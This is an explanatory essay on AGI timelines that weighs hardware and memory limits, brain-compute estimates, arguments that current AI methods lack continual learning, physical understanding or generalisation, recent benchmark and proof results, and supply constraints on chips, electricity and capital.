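Up to about 300 requests, adding users barely slows the others. Beyond that, the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit, and everyone's answers slow down. Tests on real machines show a similar trade-off. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, produced a total of 804 tokens a second on the industry benchmark MLPerf Endpoints when serving five requests at once, and 48,929 when serving 1,536. Each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32.

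Batching helps less with AI agents because the chip also has to read each user's conversation so far, which other users don't share, and agents build up very long ones. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the coding and office tasks that make up the benchmark, the median conversation grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. This makes memory more important as companies move from chatbots to agents. According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia's H200 runs models better than the H100 because it has more and faster memory, though the two chips have the same arithmetic circuits.

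### Dan Fu's reply

A week after the essay appeared, Dan Fu answered it with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads research at Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that tell a GPU what to do. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He accepts that hardware has constraints but argues that developers are far from them, because they waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of what their chips could theoretically do, and inference often uses less than 10%.

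Other evidence supports his figure for training. In a passage quoted by the commentator Vladimir Nesov, Meta reported 390 trillion operations a second per GPU while training its Llama 4 Behemoth model with 8-bit numbers. That is 20% of an H100's maximum. The Information reported utilization of around 11% at Elon Musk's company xAI, which had about 500,000 GPUs. Software can recover some of this loss. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that engineers raised utilization from 34% to 54% during 2024 when training a model of GPT-3's size on the same H100 chips.

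However, using the spare capacity Fu describes is another gain that developers can make only once. Raising utilization from 20% to 54% multiplies useful compute by 2.7, which is less than one and a half doublings. Even perfect utilization would multiply it by only five. Together AI says Fu expects the next tenfold improvement to come from fitting software and hardware together better, so some of that improvement would have to come from changes other than higher utilization, such as training with 4-bit numbers.

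Part of the waste in inference also comes from the memory bottleneck. In the example above, a chip serving one user has a utilization of about 0.3%, however well engineers write its kernels. Large gains did remain in late 2025, as Fu says, but Dettmers is right that gains of this kind run out.

Fu's second argument is that companies had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and that clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs had not yet produced a model anyone could judge. This was a good reason to ignore an apparent plateau. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might be a sign of one, but later models have not supported his suggestion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Better training methods may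 have contributed as much to this as better chips.

The two men disagree less about AI's usefulness than the titles of their pieces suggest. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both urged people to use AI agents. Dettmers thinks agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and he disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.

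### What chips have done since

When Dettmers wrote that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully", recent prices partly supported his claim. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) found that the H100 was so much more expensive than its predecessor, the A100, that buyers gained little performance per dollar. Nvidia's next big system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one rack. According to SemiAnalysis, in mid-2025 it had to be 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to justify its cost, and nobody was yet using it for the largest training runs because of reliability problems.

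Evidence from the following year counted against his prediction. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The estimate for agents covers all AI chips sold to date and scores each chip on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. Some of the increase reflects the number of chips sold, but most of the difference between the two figures comes from newer chips being better suited to running agents.

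If the chips sold before the year began had one unit each of arithmetic and agent capacity, the new chips added 1.6 units of arithmetic capacity and 3.6 of agent capacity. The new chips could therefore do about 2.25 times as much agent work as the old ones for the same arithmetic speed. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP per second would have missed this. Li measures capacity rather than cost, though, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

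Nvidia's GB300 rack costs 20% more per hour than the previous version, the GB200, and has 50% more arithmetic speed, so on specifications alone it should deliver 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The best measured result was 2.31 times, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. The newer rack's extra memory let engineers spread a very large model across its chips in an efficient arrangement that didn't fit on the older one.

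Lower precision explains only a small part of the recent gains. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the GB300 rack reached up to 65 times the performance of the H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit. These are best cases, but they suggest that the switch to 4-bit multiplied performance by about 1.5 and that other improvements account for the rest.

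Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 while giving each user at least 50 tokens a second. Nvidia chose that comparison, and a chip that saves power may still be expensive to buy.

Dettmers was wrong that chips had stopped improving in any way that matters, at least for inference. His account of the bottleneck has held up better, since many of the gains came from memory and from the links between chips. Most of the gains were also at the rack level, where he had said improvement could continue into 2026 or 2027. The next two generations of hardware will be a harder test of his argument than the last one. Chips are also only one constraint, since developers need enough power and money to use them.

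### How much hardware AGI needs

Slower improvement in chips would delay AGI only if AGI needs more hardware than developers can already obtain. Most estimates of that requirement are based on how many operations a second a computer would need to match the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence.

The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power is in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods multiplies three quantities. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives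 10^17. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP per second, near that upper limit. His estimate is high mainly because he counted a great deal of computation inside each neuron as well as between neurons. Posting on a forum as tim_dettmers, he has also argued that the brain fits far more computation into a given space than any classical computer ever will, while using only about 20 watts.

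The next table converts these estimates into numbers of chips, on the assumptions that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second (about the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers), that developers achieve Fu's 20% utilization, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to run.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Chips needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low figure) | 0.05 | $0.10 |
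| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 5 | $10 |
| 10^17 (the high end of his synapse method) | 500 | $1,000 |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 5 million | $10 million |

At the central estimate, a machine with the right software would already cost less than many professionals and might meet the cost requirement in the definition of HLMI. At Dettmers's figure, one artificial mind would need 5 million chips, and nobody would build it to save on wages. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case in between, where every robot controlled by an AGI needs 10,000 high-end GPUs. The AGI could then no longer multiply by building more robots out of scrap, because each robot would need its own share of a data centre.

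These figures leave out memory, which Dettmers argues matters most. If a machine needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would fill the main memory of 1,250 H100s, 250 times as many as in the central estimate. But identical copies of an AI can share one set of weights through batching, which brains cannot do. Those 1,250 chips would have enough arithmetic speed for about 250 copies, so the requirement could fall back to five chips per copy if the copies' separate memories were small enough.

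All of this concerns running an AGI, but developers must first train one. *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, addressed training. "Transformative" AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed it would probably use around 10^16 FLOP per second when running, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate. She then estimated the training compute in several ways, most of them based on biology, and combined these estimates with forecasts of algorithms, chip prices and spending to get a probability of transformative AI for each year. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

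The biological comparisons give very different answers. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. This is a rough estimate of the computation a person needs to grow up and learn a profession. But evolution had already shaped that brain, and Cotra's estimate for all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems was about 10^41, which is larger by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. If the compute that developers could afford doubled every year, choosing one comparison over the other would move the date of AGI by about 56 years.

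Developers have already passed the lower figure. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the lifetime estimate, and it was not AGI. Cotra had given that estimate little weight, partly because a newborn brain is much better prepared to learn than an untrained model. The upper figure isn't a requirement, since engineers don't have to repeat evolution's failures.

Estimates of the brain's computing power may not set a minimum for AI. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not how much any intelligent machine must have. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power. AI agents now do much broader work on modest hardware. In NVIDIA's test, 32 Vera Rubin chips ran Kimi K3, an AI model doing coding and office tasks, on 1,024 requests at once, so each request used about a thirty-second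 of a chip. These agents are not AGI, but they already do work that once required a human brain, with far less hardware than most estimates for matching one.

A data centre doesn't have to match the brain's low energy use either. The brain had to run on 20 watts from food, whereas a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. If silicon never matches the brain's density, AGI will be bulkier and use more electricity. That could delay AGI becoming cheaper than people, but it wouldn't make AGI impossible.

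The comparison with the brain could also underestimate the compute needed. Current models need far more text to learn a language than a child does, and a machine that learns this inefficiently might need much more compute than a brain to acquire the same abilities. How much more depends on the learning method, so counting synapses is not enough to estimate it.

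## The argument that present methods lack something essential

Many AI researchers doubt that more hardware would be enough, because they think today's learning methods lack something that general intelligence needs. In a survey for a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

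The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may describe only the people who chose the AGI questions. If half of the respondents chose them, 76% would be about 180 people.

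AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect it by 2030 if she thought someone would soon find the missing idea. The answers also predate 2026.

According to the news site The Decoder, the 24 researchers' report described AI systems as struggling with long-term planning, unable to learn continuously, lacking a humanlike memory for events, and weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. Well-known advocates now stress each of the main gaps, and the evidence varies considerably from one gap to another.

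### Learning on the job

A language model stops learning when its training ends. Within one task it can draw on all the text in front of it, but nothing it works out there changes its weights. Agents get around this by writing notes to files and reading them later.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued most forcefully that current models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills and knowledge after training has ended. He subtitled a June 2025 essay "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". In his view, large companies were slow to change their work because it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were old-fashioned. A video editor who has spent six months on one show knows what its host likes, mostly without anyone having written it down, whereas a model starts its hundredth episode with the same skills it had for the first,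 plus whatever notes it has.

Developers can't simply keep training a model, because adjusting its weights to fit new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from October 2026, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right that forgetting can be cured, the inability to keep learning may not last long.

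Whether present methods lack something essential was still an open question in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that AI models are still less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He observed that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

### Understanding the physical world

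Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language was the easy part. A language model learns by predicting the next word. He accepts that this works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. He wants to build "world models", which would learn physical rules and causes and use them to predict the results of an action. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs.

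LeCun has not softened his position. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a level 5 car, one that drives itself anywhere in any conditions (reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

LeCun's comparison between a teenager learning to drive and a self-driving car leaves out most of the teenager's experience. By 16 she has spent roughly 80,000 waking hours seeing, moving and handling things, in addition to her driving lessons. A fairer comparison would set all of this experience against all of the car's training. She would probably still be a much more efficient learner than the car, but by a smaller margin than his example implies.

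The AAAI panel's chapter on robotics gives a more careful version of the argument. A system that only reads text or watches video tends to learn which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level intelligence.

How much this gap delays AGI depends on the definition. It must close before machines can do every occupation or task, as some definitions require. Under definitions based on cognitive range, an AI could qualify without being able to drive a car, and LeCun's objection would matter only if desk work also requires understanding the physical world. Some desk work does, such as designing a part that someone must assemble.

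### New problems and few examples

The computer scientist François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In his view, a program that has practised a task millions of times may be very skilled without being intelligent, so a good test must use problems that are new to it. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, builds such tests. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can.

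The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

AI can nearly do the same. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort when it could carry forward only the notes it selected. When the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and cost a third less to run. It scored 99.9% at a lower setting. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

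This is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot handle novelty. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the methods behind human-level reasoning. Astra produced such rules itself when it needed them, writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

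The difference between 62.7% and 98.6% also bears on continual learning. Both runs used the same weights, so much of what looked like an inability to learn within a single game came from software that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. But a game is short, and nobody has shown that saved reasoning can replace years of experience in a job.

Chollet's broader argument still partly holds. Counting actions leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, which was far more than any person could read in a lifetime. Abstract games are also a small sample of "any skill". ARC Prize still presents its tests as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and plans to make them harder as models improve. By its definition, a machine is not yet general if people can keep finding problems that are easy for them and hard for AI, so a sceptic can keep writing new tests without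 changing the standard.

### Generalisation and new research ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, put the objection bluntly in a November 2025 interview with Patel: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Generalising means applying what one has learned to new situations. Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but made basic mistakes in ordinary use.

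Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because she needed so little practice. Sutskever thinks that models are like the first student, but more extreme. On this account, adding more practice problems to a model's training raises its test scores without producing the quality that made the second student good.

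He concluded that AI was leaving an "age of scaling" and returning to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. He still guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was only 5 to 20 years away, which puts the near end of his range in 2030.

Some training has carried over further than Sutskever's comparison would suggest. Patel points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were first debugged on school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many other fields. This shows that practice on one kind of problem can help with others, but the models may still need more practice than a person does, which was Sutskever's main complaint.

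### Reliability over long tasks

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who once led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving cars, told Patel that AGI was still a decade away. "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult," he said. He was cautious partly because of what he calls the march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. By his account, Tesla gained two or three nines in the five years he spent there.

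Small error rates matter because long tasks have many steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%.

| Success at each step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

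Every extra nine of reliability lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each nine takes the same amount of work, steady work makes task lengths grow exponentially, which is roughly what METR has measured in its time horizons. Karpathy's observation is therefore compatible with short timelines, depending on how long each nine takes. At METR's latest rate, task lengths grow tenfold in about a year, whereas each of Tesla's nines took about two years.

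The calculation also assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If it caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Programmers have tests that catch many errors within seconds, but a shop manager who orders the wrong stock may not find out for weeks.

Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who reviewed the evidence from 2026, considers this difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are unusual experiments, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers had to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork by themselves. He finds that models still struggle with such complex tasks.

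### The supply of text and of answers

Language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the usual rate. Meta had just trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and a training set of that size could double only a little over four times before it used the whole stock.

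Using text better can make up for some of the shortage. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, trained models using public datasets and designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering out bad text and generating synthetic text with other models. Sutton and Javed, however, call synthetic data "a big mistake".

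Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage, because a model that learns from its own attempts doesn't need people to write out the solutions. In mathematics and programming, a computer can usually check the result. For other tasks, such as using a web browser or writing a financial model in Excel, developers pay companies to build practice environments with their own scoring.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took this industry as evidence that AGI was not close. He argued that if the models were about to learn like people, there would be little point in teaching them each of these skills in advance. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a company might build the environments for the revenue they bring in now, even if it expected to replace them within a couple of years.

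### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that a computer cannot score. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in an October 2025 paper of the same name, using 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's version. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

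The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than the underlying improvement. If every project had 20 requirements and an agent had to meet them all, it would need to meet each one about 83% of the time to pass 2.5% of projects, and about 95.7% of the time to pass 41.3%. The agents' error rate would then have fallen to about a quarter of what it was. To pass 90% of projects, an agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting the remaining errors by a further factor of eight.

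These results count against the view that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. They also suggest that the reliability gap has narrowed, since a freelance project takes many hours and can fail in many ways. They provide little evidence about continual learning, because each project is a single job with a written brief that a freelancer can complete without having met the client. An agent might pass most of the index's video projects and still be a poor permanent editor for Patel's show.

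### Two famous proofs

Some of the most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics, and two of them answered questions that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks.

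The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved prize problems and that it solved one. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work.

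OpenAI then spent another 17 hours verifying the proof in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit enough for a computer to check. The Clay Institute accepts any of four versions of an answer, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof.

Credit for the proof is disputed. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had already spent almost a year on similar problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. Sutskever's objection concerns new ideas, so if the model learned some of its ideas from the two mathematicians, the proof is weaker evidence that it can produce its own.

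The second result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The hypothesis states that all these zeros lie on a single line, apart from some simple ones that mathematicians already understood. Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

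A computer can accept a proof of the wrong statement, so the checkers had more to do than run it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same result without errors.
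- Two independent tools compared his theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He is also writing an explanation for human readers, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines. For now, mathematicians can be certain that the hypothesis is true without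 fully understanding why.

Both proofs required very long chains of correct steps, so they show that AI can be extremely reliable when a checker rejects its mistakes. They also show that it can solve problems whose solutions are not in its training data. Neither the proofs nor the freelance projects involved continual learning or the physical world.

### Whether closing the gaps takes new ideas

Some abilities that people said AI fundamentally lacked have since appeared without a breakthrough. In 2024 Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much about so many fields had made no discoveries by connecting them. This sounded like a deep limitation, but Patel (2026) acknowledges in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that two years later AI was making hundreds of such connections in mathematics. Developers had mainly trained larger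 models and given them far more practice on problems with checkable answers, without first working out a theory of creativity. Some AAAI respondents might say that this practice went beyond "scaling up current approaches", which makes their prediction hard to score.

The usual answer is that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI training. A proof checker can determine exactly whether each attempt is correct, so a company can let models try millions of times and keep whatever works. But much of mathematics can't be checked this way either. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed why many real-world tasks do not fit into training environments, and how a new concept may take a century to prove useful, which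 is longer than any developer could run a training loop.

Patel accepts that AI has done best at the easily verified parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes result is of that kind, while the Riemann proof is not, since it establishes that something holds for infinitely many zeros. But he thinks the complaint matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that works. They can test a method by measuring how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen.

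A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the measurements is most of the work. Somebody has to turn a vague aim such as good judgement into a number that a model can't cheat on. Patel suggested measures such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The first is practical, and ARC-AGI-3 already comes close to it. But Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and in November Patel still thought that AI was worse than people at almost everything. A model can evidently do very well on such a test without gaining the abilities the test was meant to measure.

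He has a better argument from the history of the field. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. If AI finds a better way of learning while optimizing for a narrow score, that method may also have wider benefits, which could include continual learning.

This argument has changed Patel's own forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly happen in 2027. Karpathy's estimate of a decade and Sutskever's of 5 to 20 years both date from late 2025, before the proofs and most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index, so they are weak evidence of what either man would predict after seeing those results.

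Patel still believes that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, but he now expects AI systems with the same weakness to do the research that fixes it. If good research depends on learning from months of failed experiments, the weakness would slow that research, and his earlier, longer forecast would look better than his new one.

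## Whether computing power can keep growing, and what a slowdown would do to the dates

Past progress in AI came with enormous growth in computing power, and forecasters disagree about what will happen when that growth slows. Most people who expect AGI soon think either that it will arrive before the slowdown or that better algorithms will make up for the slower growth in hardware. People with longer timelines expect shortages of chips, electricity or money to hold back other progress in AI, including the search for better algorithms.

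In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

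Higher spending accounts for more of this growth than better chips do. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and total performance grows 2.5-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. If spending levelled off, companies would still buy more computing power each year, but only about 50% more than the year before.

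The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Compute for training the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. This can't last, because a company that starts with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would need all of it in just under five years.

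### Chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory. Packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the dies and does the packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Three other companies make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies.

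Memory is now the tightest of these. It replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Chip designers have added to the shortage by putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Extra memory was behind much of the recent improvement in running AI agents, but the shortage limits how many chips companies can buy.

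Packaging capacity is still growing quickly, but its growth rate is falling. The table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 to 2025 and trade press figures for 2026 to 2028. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the previous year |
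|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (reported) | 200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

To sustain 2.5-fold growth on these figures, each wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, and about 1.9 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. A new chip generation might achieve one such increase, but two in consecutive years would be hard. TSMC could still add capacity, and some chip designers are considering Intel's packaging instead.

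The supply of advanced logic chips will probably tighten next, because Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of 3-nanometre wafers. So far AI companies have been able to outbid makers of phones and PCs. If AI's use of advanced wafers, which was 12% of the total in 2025, doubled every year while total output grew by a quarter a year, AI would need every advanced wafer by about 2030. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that supply was already short in September.

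TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's Chinese report on its October investor call, *台积电法说会*. But a 3-nanometre plant it has just added will not start mass production until the first half of 2028. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said customers kept raising their orders and he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

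### Electricity

AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power of the largest site has doubled about every ten months. Epoch AI found that the site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At these rates, each watt does about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

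That improvement is too slow to keep electricity use flat. If AI draws 30 gigawatts now, and computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would draw about 280 gigawatts by mid-2030. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. The world has enough fuel for this, so growth is more likely to be limited first by how fast power companies can add generators and grid connections where developers want to build. In most current accounts, chips run short before electricity does, but four more years of growth at this rate could reverse the order.

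### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, estimates that they plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, most of it on AI, and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left from their businesses after this spending, fell by 70% to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

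Epoch AI had predicted something close to this by extending two trends for the same four companies and Oracle. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%, so spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies are still profitable because the cost of a data centre is deducted from profit gradually over its life, but further growth at this pace requires outside money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion in equity. The bond investor PIMCO counts another $822 billion in future lease payments that do not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets, and says the latest very large bond sales have begun to test how much debt buyers will take.

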